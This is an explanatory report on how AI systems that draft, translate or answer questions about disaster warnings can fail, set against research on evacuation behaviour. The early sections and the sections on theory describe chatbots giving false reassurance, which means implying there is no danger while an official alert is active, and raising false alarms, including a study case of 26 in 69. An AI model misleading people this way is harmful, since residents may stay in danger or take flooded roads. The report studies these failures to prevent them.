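# How protective instructions from AI systems can fail during disasters

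## Public warnings and the places where AI enters them

A protective instruction tells people what to do about a hazard, and where and when to do it. Examples include "leave this zone by noon," "stay indoors" and "go to high ground." Governments have long issued such instructions by siren, radio and television, and more recently by mobile phone. AI systems now draft alerts for officials, translate them, choose routes for drivers, and answer questions from people who suspect something is wrong.

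Suppose a river town has heavy rain one night, and the National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, has a flash flood warning in force for the county. A resident who has turned off alerts on her phone doesn't know about the warning and asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she should leave. The chatbot, which has no access to official alerts, gives her a sensible packing list and suggests checking the forecast in the morning, so she goes to bed. The reply contains no false statements, but it implies that the night is an ordinary one. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) calls this failure false reassurance, defined as telling someone, outright or by implication, that there is no danger while an official alert is active. Fadurudeen replayed 69 cases built from real Weather Service alerts to an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude.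 When the assistant had no access to the alerts and only a neutral prompt, it gave false reassurance in 26 of the 69 cases, every time by implication.

### From the hazard to the order

An official warning must go through six steps before it helps anyone: detection, decision, drafting, sending, receipt and action. River gauges, radar, seismometers and forecasters detect hazards, as do people who see smoke and report it.

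In the United States, state and local governments decide whether to order an evacuation, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) helps when a state asks. State and local powers vary, as the list of state laws in FEMA's *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* (2025) shows. The governors of Colorado, Florida, Georgia and Kansas may "direct and compel" people to leave a threatened area. The governor of Illinois may only recommend that people leave, but can close the area to anyone trying to return. In Alabama, a local government can compel an evacuation only under the direction of the governor or the state emergency agency. Washington State has no statutory authority to issue evacuations, according to the Washington Military Department's *All-Hazard Evacuation Annex*; its counties and cities hold that power. California also leaves most of the power with local governments. The officers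 there who may close and clear a dangerous area include sheriffs, local health officials and supervising lifeguards, according to *California Mass Evacuation Laws*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Evacuation orders also differ from advice in what they require. The Federal Highway Administration's *Federal, State, Local, and Transportation Roles in Evacuations* defines a voluntary evacuation as a warning of a threat that exists or is likely soon, with the choice left to residents, and a mandatory evacuation as a warning of an imminent threat that requires people to leave. The consequences of refusing a mandatory order vary by jurisdiction. In Kentucky, police may remove or arrest people who refuse once a written order has been issued, while no law in the District of Columbia allows officials to physically remove a resident.

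Forecasters advise the officials who decide on evacuations. The State of Rhode Island's *How Evacuation Decisions Are Made* describes local officials making the decision after conference calls with state officials and the National Weather Service. They try to get people out of storm surge zones and mobile homes before winds reach 39 miles per hour, and to let them travel in daylight. In all these states, officials hold the power to order an evacuation. A chatbot's advice to leave has no legal standing, and if it tells someone to stay, it may be contradicting an order.

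### How an alert travels

An alerting authority is a public body legally permitted to send official warnings. The United States has more than 1,800 of them on its national system, according to FEMA's *Integrated Public Alert & Warning System*. FEMA's *Alerting Authorities* calls the person at each authority who writes and issues the alert the "alert originator".

The originator uses commercial alerting software, which packages the message in the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format that phone networks, broadcasters and websites can all read. The software sends it to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which FEMA runs. IPAWS confirms who the sender is, checks that the message fits the format, and sends the alert to several networks at once, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026). Neither check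 tests whether the content is true, so an alert that sends people down a flooded road will pass if its sender and format are valid.

Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) are the short messages that make a phone sound and vibrate. Cell towers broadcast them to every capable phone in a chosen area, so nobody has to sign up, and visitors get them as well as residents. Under the rules that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reviews in *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), a WEA can be up to 360 characters long, with a second version of up to 90 characters for older networks. Carriers must reach the whole target area and send the alert no more than a tenth of a mile beyond it. The rule has exceptions for older phones and for phones with location services off, so people outside the danger area may still get the message. Carriers also differ in whether they keep repeating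 an alert for people who drive into the area later. Users can switch off every kind of alert except the National Alert.

The Emergency Alert System (EAS) does the same job on radio and television. Stations receive alerts from IPAWS over the internet or by monitoring other stations that relay them. The older EAS codes target a county or part of a county, which is much less precise than the area an official can draw for a phone alert.

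Not every town can send alerts through IPAWS directly. A 2020 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 70 percent of the population had a local alerting authority with access to IPAWS. The Congressional Research Service notes that local officials elsewhere may have to ask the state to send an alert, which takes time.

Other countries have similar systems. Australia's AusAlert, which also broadcasts from cell towers, went live on 1 October 2026. Its messages can be up to 1,395 characters long but are only in English. Japan's J-Alert sends national warnings by satellite and can set off municipal loudspeakers without a local operator.

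Once a warning goes out, people have to receive it and act on it. Before acting, they check the warning and discuss it with others, which is called milling. They might phone a neighbor, look at the river, or turn on the television. Asking a chatbot is also milling, and this is how a system with no official role becomes part of the warning process. Compliance means following the instruction within the time it allows.

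### Five roles for AI, and who checks the output

Drafting warnings for an official is the AI role that changes the existing process least. A manager gives a language model the facts and gets back a phone alert, a longer broadcast text and a social media post. This is attractive because, as Snair, Miller and Erwin explain in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, staff in a disaster have to fit the same warning to a dozen platforms, each with its own limits and rules. AlertMedia, a company that sells notification software, offers an assistant that prepares drafts "for human review". The alert originator does this review, and FEMA requires authorities to review the relevant fields of a Wireless Emergency Alert before they transmit it.

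That check is weaker when staff use AI unofficially. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most emergency management agencies do not permit employees to use generative AI, but that most experts in the field think its use in state and local departments is probably already pervasive. A supervisor who does not know that a model wrote the draft has little reason to look for a model's mistakes. FEMA's own drafting tool, the Message Design Dashboard, puts the check earlier. It assembles alerts from a database of protective guidance that subject experts vetted in advance, covering more than 50 hazards.

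Translation is more automated. Almost 69 million US residents speak a language other than English at home (Yoksoulian, 2026). The National Weather Service began translating some of its products with AI in 2021, and GAO (2026) lists AI-translated forecasts and warnings in five languages, though not yet nationwide. About a quarter of forecast offices were taking part, along with the National Hurricane Center, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). The National Weather Service says that after an office issues the English text, the models translate it automatically and the translation appears in near real time. Professional translators and bilingual forecasters trained the models, but the agency's description doesn't include a step where one of them reads each translation before the public does.

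The FCC's rule in the Federal Register (2025) requires carriers to support templates for the most common and most urgent phone alerts in English, thirteen other spoken languages and American Sign Language. In the written templates, the sender fills in only the agency, the place, the time and an optional web link. People can check each template once, without time pressure, but it cannot convey anything its writers did not foresee, such as which bridge is out.

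An agency chatbot answers residents' questions under the agency's name, so residents may reasonably treat each answer as an official statement. Staff can choose the pages it draws on and test it before launch, but nobody reviews individual answers before residents see them. FEMA's review rule suits a WEA because the same message goes to a whole area, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer to every question.

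The general assistant in the river town has no official role. Its developer trains and tests it for questions of every kind, and emergency officials normally see none of its answers. It can receive alerts only if the developer has connected it to a source of them. One such source is IPAWS, which posts public alerts to an internet feed that companies can use after signing an agreement with FEMA. Without that connection, the resident has to check the answer herself, but she asked because she lacked the information needed to do so.

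Finally, some systems send alerts or choose routes without a person approving each one. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake early warning system, detects an earthquake near its source and alerts places that the shaking has not yet reached. The alert can arrive only seconds before the shaking, so a machine has to decide whether to send it. ShakeAlert makes that decision with seismological algorithms and uses no language model. Navigation apps choose a road for each driver from maps and traffic data. Engineers test both kinds of system beforehand and can study their errors afterward.

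### Right or wrong, followed or not

Whichever role the system plays, two things decide how an instruction turns out: whether it was right, and whether people followed it.

A "right" instruction here means one that is right for the person receiving it, given the hazard information and official orders available at that moment. A county's order to evacuate ahead of a hurricane can therefore have been right even if the hurricane turns away. The term "false alarm" covers both a warning of a hazard that does not arrive and an alarm raised when no alert is in force. The first may still have been a right instruction, but the second usually was not. Chatbots do produce the second kind. When given alert data but only a neutral prompt, the assistant that Fadurudeen tested raised some alarm in most of the control cases, where no alert was active. A right instruction can also become wrong as conditions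 change. Advice to take the valley road may be right at four o'clock but wrong if the system still gives it at five, when the road is under water.

| | People follow it | People do not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The instruction is right** | Compliance. Overcompliance begins here too, when others act on an instruction meant for someone else | Refusal, or milling that uses up the time available |
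| **The instruction is wrong** | People stay because of false reassurance, leave because of a false alarm, or take a dangerous road. Overtrust makes all of these likelier | No direct harm, though the sender may lose trust that a later, correct warning needs |

Overcompliance is protective action by people the instruction did not cover, or action that goes further than the instruction. When people evacuate this way, researchers call it shadow evacuation. The instruction may have been right for the zone it named, but people in the next zone left as well. Overtrust, in the bottom row, means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. A single bad outcome does not prove overtrust, since a person can reasonably trust a system that is nearly always right and still encounter one of its errors.

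False reassurance is hard to study because following it means doing nothing. Driving away on bad advice leaves a trace in traffic counts and shelter registers, but a family that stays home because of bad advice looks like any other family that stayed home.

The grid also separates the evidence into two kinds. Tests of language models score answers against correct ones, so they measure the row (whether the advice is right) but not what a frightened person would do with it. Studies of evacuees measure the column (how people respond), mostly for warnings that people wrote. A claim that AI advice will injure people in a disaster needs both kinds of evidence, and also evidence that the hazard will reach them.

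One failure does not fit in any cell, because the grid covers each person separately. In convergence, many people take the same road or go to the same shelter at once because they received the same advice. Each person follows a correct instruction, but together they block the road. Emergency managers try to prevent this by moving people in stages. Under FEMA guidance from 2019, as summarized by the trade publication Domestic Preparedness, jurisdictions evacuate zone by zone so that they move as few people as necessary. Officials who do this can see the whole evacuation area. A conversational system answers residents separately and does not track how many others it has advised unless its designers build that in, so it can recommend the same good road to all of them.

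## Theory of how people turn a warning into action

People rarely act on a warning the moment it arrives. They first work out what it means, consider whether it applies to them, and look for someone to confirm it. Social scientists have studied this behavior since the 1950s, and two models organize much of what they learned. Both models are older than chatbots built on large language models.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

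*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) presents the older model, built from a review of more than 200 studies. In this model, a person hears the warning, understands it, believes it, personalizes it (concludes that it applies to them), decides what to do and does it. People also seek confirmation of the warning throughout this process, which affects every step.

"Understanding" here means attaching some meaning to the words, right or wrong. One resident hears "flood" and pictures a wall of water, while another pictures ankle-deep water. People can also stop or be delayed at any step. A man may believe the river will flood but think his street is safe, or a family may decide to leave and then lose time looking for the cat.

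Mileti and Sorensen say the order of the steps is typical but can vary. Their exceptions include a teenager who evacuates to skip school and an older woman who goes only because her daughter insists. New information also restarts the process, so people usually make several decisions before they leave home.

The warnings that work best specify the place, the hazard, the time left and the action to take. They are also consistent with one another, and people hear them often and through several channels. Education, past experience, owning a car and having friends nearby affect the response too, but Mileti and Sorensen think a good warning reduces the influence of such differences. Mileti and Peek (2000) concluded that the same principles hold for floods, earthquakes, tornadoes, explosions and toxic chemicals. The evidence for the model is uneven. Many of the studies rely on simple correlations.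 In 1990 Mileti and Sorensen knew of no study that had measured all the factors together, and they offered the model as a hypothesis.

### The Protective Action Decision Model

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) starts with everything that might alert a person, including warnings, environmental cues such as the roar of a tornado, and social cues such as neighbors packing their cars. The person has to receive the information, pay attention to it and understand it. Before a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast warnings, but residents who listened to Spanish-language stations never received them.

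The information then shapes three kinds of perception. People form a view of the threat, mainly of what it could do to them personally. They judge the possible actions, including how well each would work and how much money, time and effort it would take. They also judge how expert and trustworthy the authorities, news media, neighbors and others involved are, and whose job it is to provide protection. People then face a series of questions, shown here for the river-town resident who asked a chatbot whether to leave.

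| Stage | Her question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is there a real threat? | An active flash flood warning, or the sight of the river rising |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | Whether her house is in the area likely to flood |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | Knowing that she could drive to high ground or go upstairs |
| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | Whether the road out is still dry |
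| Implementation | Must I do it now? | How soon the water will reach the road |

Someone who doesn't know enough to act on a warning works out what else she needs to know, where to get it and whether she needs it immediately. She then starts the decision process again with what she has learned. People usually check with a different source through a different channel, for example by phoning a friend after hearing a siren. A vague warning can keep them searching until it is too late to leave. Even someone who has firmly decided to leave may be unable to if she has no car or her children are across town.

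Few people go through every stage in order. Lindell and Perry allow that people might comply immediately and without question if the source is extremely credible or powerful, even if it explains nothing. They also report mixed support for the model. Perceived risk usually predicts evacuation, but tests of the longer causal chains have found only part of the expected effect, and some components remain largely untested.

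### Panic is rare and delay is common

Officials have often kept warnings short or held them back for fear of panic. Mileti and Sorensen found that panic occurs only when people are in an enclosed space, face an immediate threat of death, and have too few exits for everyone to escape in time. Lindell and Perry agree that panic is rare, and attribute poor responses more often to inadequate information than to faulty thinking. A developer who tunes an assistant to keep frightened people calm may therefore be guarding against panic when inadequate information is the more likely problem.

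People often delay acting on a warning. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes three sources of delay: milling (looking for more information and checking with others), gathering the family, and preparing to act. Parents tend to wait until their children are with them, and pet owners until they know they can bring their animals. These delays can overlap, since one person can search for news while another packs.

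The term "milling" goes back to the sociologists Turner and Killian, according to PreventionWeb, and Mileti later applied it to warnings. People mill, or look for more information before acting, even when the threat is extreme. UGA College of Public Health's *Don't panic* reports that after Hawaii's false missile alert, most of the residents surveyed looked for more information instead of sheltering immediately.

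Milling also spreads the warning. In the emergencies that Mileti and Sorensen compared, a median of 38 percent of the people warned had first heard from someone other than an official source. A resident who phones her neighbor to check a flood warning may be the first to tell the neighbor about it, but if she asks a chatbot instead, she alerts nobody else.

Lindell and Perry note that seeking confirmation of a warning can eventually raise compliance but always delays it. Better messages reduce the need for confirmation. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2018) found that longer mobile alerts made people less inclined to search for confirmation than shorter ones did. The study measured respondents' intentions, not their behavior in an emergency.

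People also catch wrong warnings by checking other sources, which works better when the sources are independent. Suppose each source fails to mention an active flood warning one time in ten. Two sources that fail independently will both miss it one time in a hundred. If the second merely repeats the first, both will miss it one time in ten, no matter how often the resident checks. Most real sources are only partly independent. Radio and television may both relay the same official alert, whereas looking at the river doesn't depend on either. Checking can also mislead people, for instance if a neighbor insists that the south side of town never floods.

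### When one assistant supplies the warning, the confirmation and the route

The following hypothetical example is based on inference from the two models, not on an experimental finding. An assistant tells the resident about a flood, answers "yes" when she asks if it is sure, and gives her a road to take.

If the assistant is right, she should leave sooner than she would after a siren or a short alert, because it can answer all five of her questions in one conversation and include details that a broadcast leaves out. Lindell and Perry give the example of notices that tell people to boil their drinking water without specifying whether they also need boiled water for ice or brushing their teeth. A conversational system could answer those questions as they came up.

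Relying on an AI assistant to confirm its own evacuation route removes a safeguard if the route is wrong. A resident who asks "are you sure?" gets a second answer based on the same data, not a check against another source. If those data omit a road closure, she may not find out until she reaches the water. Mileti and Sorensen observed that most people will not follow an instruction unless it comes with a reason that makes sense to them. This protects people less from a language model than from a mistaken official who gives an order without a reason, because the model can write a plausible reason for taking the wrong road as easily as for the right one.

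False reassurance should be even harder to catch than a false alarm. People have a motive to check an alarm because acting on it takes money and effort, whereas reassurance requires no action. Reassurance also fits the habit, described by Lindell and Perry, of treating the surroundings as normal despite evidence to the contrary. Once the resident accepts that there is no threat, she has no reason to ask the remaining questions in the table.

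Some designers want users to do less checking. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) cites both behavioral models and presents Climate RADAR, which gives each user personalized recommendations. In Lim's study of 52 people, those who received generic alerts reported a heavier mental workload than those who received the system's advice. Many in the generic-alert group also needed to compare several sources, which Lim treats as friction and delay. In Climate RADAR, software compares the language model's advice with a computed risk index, and uncertain cases go to a human operator. The software comparison should catch advice that misstates the index, but it can't detect errors in the index itself. Lim's small study of usability and response doesn't show whether users would notice such errors.

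This prediction may be too gloomy. The resident can still check the warning by looking outside, phoning someone or asking neighbors, and the National Academies say that this milling occurs regardless of the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. She will stop checking only if she gives the assistant the extreme credibility that Lindell and Perry describe as an exception, rather than treating it as one more source. Experiments on overtrust can test whether people do this.

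### When an instruction does more good than harm

The behavioral models explain how people respond to an instruction. To judge whether to give one, analysts use a separate rule that weighs the harm of acting against the harm of waiting. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard arrives, *C* the harm done by the protective action, and *L* the harm it prevents if the hazard arrives. Acting causes harm *C* whether or not the hazard arrives. Not acting leads to harm *L* with probability *p*, or *pL* on average. So acting is better when *pL* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C/L*.

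*Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) applies the rule to Mount Vesuvius. It puts the loss from a three-month evacuation at about 8,000 euros per person and values a life saved at 800,000 euros, based on what the authorities were already offering families to move away from the volcano. The loss per person is thus 1 percent of the value of a life. If leaving would save the life of one evacuee in ten if the volcano erupted, the threshold is 0.01 divided by 0.1, or 10 percent. A 10 percent chance of eruption therefore justifies an evacuation, though a scientist may think it too low for a public warning. Ordering evacuations at exactly that threshold would be the right decision even though nine out of ten would turn out to be unnecessary.

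A simpler example counts only deaths. The numbers are invented, though real evacuations do cause deaths among frail people. Suppose that moving kills 2 people per 100,000, that staying kills 200 per 100,000 if the flood arrives, and that everyone who leaves gets out in time. The threshold is 2/200, or 1 percent. For frail residents, such as nursing home patients, suppose that moving kills 40 per 100,000 and the other numbers stay the same. Their threshold is 40/200, or 20 percent. When the chance of a flood is between 1 and 20 percent, everyone except the frail residents should leave.

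This is why personalized instructions are appealing. The table gives the expected deaths in a town of 100,000 people, 10,000 of them frail, if everyone follows the instructions.

| Chance of flood | Everyone stays | Everyone leaves | Frail stay, others leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 15% | 30 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 100 | 5.8 | 11.8 |

Tailored advice can prevent more deaths than a general evacuation order, but it depends more on current information. At a 5 percent chance of flooding, it cuts expected deaths by about half compared with a general evacuation. But if the assistant is still using the 5 percent figure after the forecast has risen to 50 percent, it will keep telling frail residents to stay, and expected deaths will be about twice what a general evacuation would have caused. An official using the same outdated figure would still have been right to order everyone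 out rather than tell everyone to stay. Moving the whole town causes 5.8 deaths, and staying causes 200 if the flood arrives, so a general evacuation reduces expected deaths whenever the chance of flooding is above 2.9 percent.

The benefit also depends on the system correctly identifying who is frail. At a 15 percent chance of flooding, the benefit disappears if the system mistakes about 4 percent of the other residents for frail and tells them to stay. At a 5 percent chance, it would have to make that mistake with about 42 percent of them. The flood-probability thresholds for leaving can also change within hours. If people leave so late that moving prevents only half the deaths, both thresholds double, to 2 and 40 percent.

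Officials already adjust instructions for broad groups. The EPA's *Protective Action Guides and Planning Guidance for Radiological Incidents* advises against evacuation when the projected radiation dose is below 1 rem over four days, because moving large numbers of people is itself risky. For people who cannot move easily, sheltering in place may be preferable at up to 5 rem. But the EPA uses the same calculation, based on adults, to decide when people of any age should evacuate, because children's whole-body doses are typically no more than 15 percent higher and, the agency argues, simple rules help communities act in time.

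The behavioral models suggest another reason for caution, again by inference. Neighbors who see a frail couple staying home may take it as a sign that there is no danger. And a household that prefers to leave together may not accept an instruction for the grandmother to stay while her daughter goes. They might all leave or all stay, but the calculation above assumes that they separate.

### What the theory cannot settle

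Both models come from research on people who got their warnings from officials, broadcasters, neighbors and their own senses. Lindell and Perry say their model typically applies to emergency managers addressing many people at once, in contrast to health programs, which tailor advice to individuals over months or years. An AI assistant that gives individual advice within minutes fits neither description.

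It is also unclear how residents view an assistant as a source. A resident who sees it as a channel for the National Weather Service may credit it with the agency's expertise, while one who sees it as something like a well-read friend may want a second opinion. The decision model allows for either judgment but can't be used to predict which one a resident will make. Recent work that combines the model with AI mostly has a different purpose. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (2025), for example, uses language models to predict from survey answers whether residents evacuated from wildfires, not to study how they respond to advice from a machine.

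Theory also cannot quantify the tradeoff between acting quickly and checking the instruction first. In 2012, Lindell and Perry knew of no research on how long people take to prepare themselves mentally for protective action. Without those data and the assistant's error rates, nobody can calculate whether the minutes saved by skipping a phone call are worth the mistakes the call would have caught. The answer will probably differ between a tornado, when people may have only those minutes to act, and a hurricane two days away.

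## Studies of past evacuations: who leaves, who stays and who leaves without need

Much of what researchers know about how people respond to warnings comes from surveys that ask them, after a disaster, what they did. Researchers have had many evacuations to study. Dotson and Jones (2005), working for the US nuclear regulator, identified 230 evacuations of 1,000 or more people in the United States between January 1990 and June 2003, about one every three weeks. Surveys of such evacuations measure how many people follow an instruction and how many act on one meant for somebody else.

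### Asking people afterwards

Most of these studies are household surveys. Researchers sample addresses or telephone numbers in and around the threatened area. They ask each household whether and when it left and what it had heard beforehand, then compare the households that left with those that stayed.

*Evacuation from Natural Disasters* (Thompson, Garfin and Silver, 2017) reviewed 83 papers on what predicts evacuation, published between 1961 and 2016. Fifty-nine of the studies dealt with hurricanes and cyclones and only three with firestorms, and 71 took place in the United States or its territories. Research on evacuees is therefore mostly about Americans facing hurricanes, which usually give days of notice, whereas a wildfire or flash flood may give much less.

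Response rates ranged from 1.5 percent to 95.6 percent and averaged about 57 percent, but 33 of the 83 studies did not report one. A low response rate can bias the results if people who left are more willing to answer than people who stayed. Suppose half of a town evacuates, and 60 percent of those who left answer the survey but only 40 percent of those who stayed do. The survey will then show that 60 percent of the town left. According to Thompson and colleagues, only one study in their review, the wildfire survey *Differences in Information Needs for Wildfire Evacuees and Non Evacuees* (McCaffrey, Velez and Briefel, 2013), followed up with a group of people who had not replied. These people differed from the respondents in their demographics and in their answers to key questions.

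Memory is another source of error. Some researchers in the review interviewed people within days of the disaster, and one team waited seven years. People who got out safely may remember their original intentions differently from people who tried to leave and couldn't. The best remedy is to survey people before and after the disaster, but only two of the 83 studies did so. PreventionWeb describes a later survey of more than 1,600 Floridians in the 60 hours before Hurricane Irma made landfall, with a second round four to six weeks later.

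Respondents can also be wrong about whether they live in a danger zone. In the Irma study, some people's view of their own evacuation risk did not match the official map. Such errors make shadow evacuation especially hard to measure, because researchers have to know which evacuees lived outside the zone. Some teams map each respondent's address themselves, but this doesn't work if the address is a post-office box.

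Location records from mobile phones don't depend on people's memories. They can show when a phone left a neighborhood, which road it took and how far it went. This is especially useful for studying wildfires, where a road can close if people leave an hour later. But the records don't show why the owner left or which warning the owner had seen, so researchers still need surveys.

### What predicts leaving

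Earl Baker, a geographer at Florida State University, reviewed surveys from at least twelve hurricanes between 1961 and 1989. He concluded in 1991 that evacuation depends most on how exposed the area is and what public officials do. In most places, people who heard an official notice to leave, or believed they had heard one, were more than twice as likely to go. Residents of mobile homes and people who thought their own home could flood also left more often. Knowing a lot about hurricanes made little difference, and neither long residence on the coast nor past experience of hurricanes was a good predictor of who left.

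Later research mostly agrees. *Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) combined 38 studies of responses to real hurricanes with 11 studies of hypothetical ones. People were consistently more likely to leave if they received an official warning, lived in a mobile home or a risk area, saw the storm or other people's reactions to it, or expected severe personal harm.

Across 16 studies of real hurricanes, the average correlation between an official warning and leaving was 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of a town received the warning and half of the town left, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that 68 percent of those warned left, against 32 percent of the rest. That ratio is close to the one Baker reported. Seeing friends or neighbors leave had a correlation of 0.32 across eight studies, and living in a risk area had one of 0.17.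 Whether a household got an official warning apparently matters more than where it usually looks for information, since the correlation was only 0.02 for generally relying on the authorities and 0.03 for relying on the news media.

Officials give the strongest orders where the danger is greatest, so a correlation between warnings and departures doesn't prove that the warnings caused people to leave. An analysis of 1,277 households surveyed after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita adjusted for location, expected damage, other sources of information and household characteristics. Each additional point on its scale of official warnings was still associated with roughly double the odds of leaving. The adjustment can't remove differences that nobody measured, but it makes a purely accidental link less likely.

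In studies of hypothetical storms, the correlation between official warnings and planned evacuation was only 0.15, less than half the figure for real storms. Storm intensity had a correlation of 0.31 with planned evacuation but only 0.07 with actual evacuation. People seem to overestimate how much a storm's category will influence them and underestimate how much an official warning will. *What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* used a hypothetical hurricane and found that intentions to evacuate depended most on believing that evacuation works and that staying home could lead to injury. Both beliefs may well matter in a real storm, but their relative importance could differ. Experiments that ask people what they would do after reading a chatbot's advice have the same weakness.

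There is less agreement about which kinds of people leave. Thompson and colleagues report that studies most often associate evacuation with being a woman, younger or White. But the average correlations across studies of real hurricanes, including studies that found no association, are close to zero: 0.08 for being a woman, −0.01 for age and 0.01 for being White. *Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021), a meta-analysis of 36 studies, also describes earlier findings as inconsistent. Planners may find practical circumstances more useful than demographics. Thompson and colleagues report that households with pets left less often, and that one study found the same of households with a disabled member.

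### How many people follow an order

Baker's review found that more than 90 percent of residents left high-risk barrier islands and open coasts when officials issued forceful notices and got them to the public. Evacuation rates are often lower. Newswise's *Andrew had little effect on hurricane evacuation response* reports that only 70 percent of the people on Miami-Dade County's barrier islands left before Hurricane Andrew in 1992. Ten years after Andrew, Baker did not expect the public to do any better. A mail survey in Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina found that 87 percent had left one risk area and 85 percent had left another, both under evacuation orders.

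Thompson and colleagues found that people consistently left more often under a mandatory order than under a voluntary one, in both real and hypothetical disasters. An assistant that reports an "evacuation notice" without saying whether it is mandatory or voluntary omits information that affects people's decisions.

All these rates depend on who was available to answer. No survey can reach people who stayed and died, and mail surveys have trouble reaching people whose homes the storm destroyed.

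### Three Mile Island, 1979

On Wednesday, March 28, 1979, an accident began at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. At 12:30 on Friday afternoon, Governor Thornburgh recommended evacuation only for pregnant women and preschool-age children within five miles of the plant.

Interviews over the following months suggest that about 52 percent of people living within 20 miles left. In the largest sample, 14 percent of respondents had a preschool child and about a third lived within five miles, the area the governor named. If young families were spread evenly, roughly one respondent in twenty had a preschool child and lived in that area. Pregnant women would add a little to that share. The share of people who left was therefore several times the share the advice covered, even allowing for parents who went with their children.

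People did take notice of the governor's advice. An estimated 77 percent of those with a preschool child in the family left, compared with 48 percent of the others. Distance also made a difference. Within five miles, 62 percent left, but so did 48 percent of those farther away, even though the advice did not apply to them.

The timing suggests a link between the departures and the governor's advice. Of those who left, fewer than 5 percent went on Wednesday or Thursday, and almost 60 percent went on Friday, the day he issued it. But other news came from the plant that day, so we can't know how many would have left without the advice. Zeigler and colleagues, geographers who studied the evacuation, offered their explanations as hypotheses because they had only this one case.

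Part of the overcompliance came from families staying together. A separate survey for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that 66 percent of households within five miles had at least one member who left, and that few households split up. This supports the doubt about instructions that send one family member away and keep another at home, since an instruction for a toddler is in practice also an instruction for the toddler's parents and siblings.

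The advice to move small children living within five miles of the nuclear plant doesn't explain why people without small children left from ten or fifteen miles away. They may have reasoned that a danger serious enough to move those children could reach adults a little farther out. People can't easily check this, because they can't see radiation coming as they could a rising river.

These figures are also uncertain because the interviewers relied on people's own estimates of how far they lived from the plant. The Commission's survey had found that some people who lived more than five miles away thought they lived closer. But the departure rates for the five-mile area are similar in both surveys, which makes a large error less likely.

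### Hurricane Rita, 2005

In September 2005, forecasters expected Hurricane Rita to come ashore near Galveston, Texas, as a Category 4 storm. Hurricane Katrina had struck less than a month before, and Houston had taken in more than 200,000 people who had fled New Orleans (Public Health Watch, 2026). *Reflection on Lessons Learned* (Baker, 2017) reports that nearly 3.7 million people then left the Texas coast and calls this the largest emergency evacuation in US history.

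*Most Say They'd Evacuate Again* (Mack, 2005) describes a poll of Harris County and seven neighboring counties. It found that about half of the area's residents left, including 62 percent of those in areas where officials had called for evacuation and 42 percent of those elsewhere. These figures imply that about half of evacuees came from outside the evacuation areas, though the share could be anywhere from about 40 to 60 percent because the overall figure is rounded.

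Officials asked people in storm surge areas to leave on Wednesday, September 21, and about a third of the evacuees left that day. More than half left on Thursday, after the most alarming forecast of the week. Nearly half of the evacuees traveled in groups that took more than one car, though some of these groups could have fit in one. One woman told the newspaper that a three-hour drive had taken her family 21 hours. Of all evacuees, 21 percent spent 20 hours or more on the road, and nearly one in ten turned around and went home. The storm came ashore near the Louisiana border and largely spared Houston.

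Only one evacuee in five gave an evacuation order as the main reason for leaving, while about 70 percent said they were afraid of the storm. People from outside the evacuation areas were slightly more afraid of its effects than people from the more vulnerable areas. *Who Evacuates When Hurricanes Approach?* (Stein, Dueñas‐Osorio and Subramanian, 2010), using a survey of the same eight counties, found that the media, neighbors and perceived risk from wind all influenced the decision. An evacuation order based on storm surge doesn't address a fear of wind. One woman in the newspaper's report was mainly worried about the large trees around her house.

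Some of the people whom surveys count as shadow evacuees were following official instructions. Houston's mayor had urged everyone who had ever experienced flooding to leave. Harris County is very flat and floods often, so this included many people who lived well away from the coast. The instruction was too broad, and better compliance would only have put more cars on the road.

The table compares departure rates inside and outside the areas at highest risk. The mail survey covered the Galveston side of the coast and the area around Sabine Lake, near the Louisiana border.

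| Evacuation and survey | Left from inside the area | Left from outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, interviews | 62% (within 5 miles) | 48% (beyond 5 miles) |
| Rita, poll of eight Houston-area counties | 62% | 42% |
| Rita, mail survey, Galveston side | 76–95% | 36% |
| Rita, mail survey, Sabine Lake side | 94–100% | 78% |

The two Rita surveys agree fairly well about people outside the Houston area but not about people inside it. They divided the region differently, and some of the mail survey's coastal groups were tiny, including one with 17 respondents. The 78 percent for the Sabine Lake side also needs careful interpretation. Those households lived inland of the surge zones, but the hurricane came ashore nearby, and leaving may have been wise even for people not under an evacuation order.

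Rita and Three Mile Island are also extreme cases that researchers study because so many people left. They show how large shadow evacuation can become, but they can't be used to predict its usual size. Texas changed its plans after Rita and had better results in later storms, according to Karen Baker. Even so, when Public Health Watch asked Harris County's deputy emergency coordinator in 2026 whether people would leave when told to, he said it was "going to be impossible to predict."

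### Deaths caused by leaving

Karen Baker attributes more than 100 of at least 119 deaths in Hurricane Rita to the evacuation. US Deadly Events' *2005 — Sep 22-24, Hurricane Rita, FL Keys, Louisiana and especially Texas* lists other counts. One medical study counted 90 evacuation deaths in Texas, and the Houston Chronicle counted 107. The National Hurricane Center's report gives 62 deaths in all, 7 of them caused directly by the storm. The totals depend on whether the person counting includes deaths such as a heart attack in a traffic jam.

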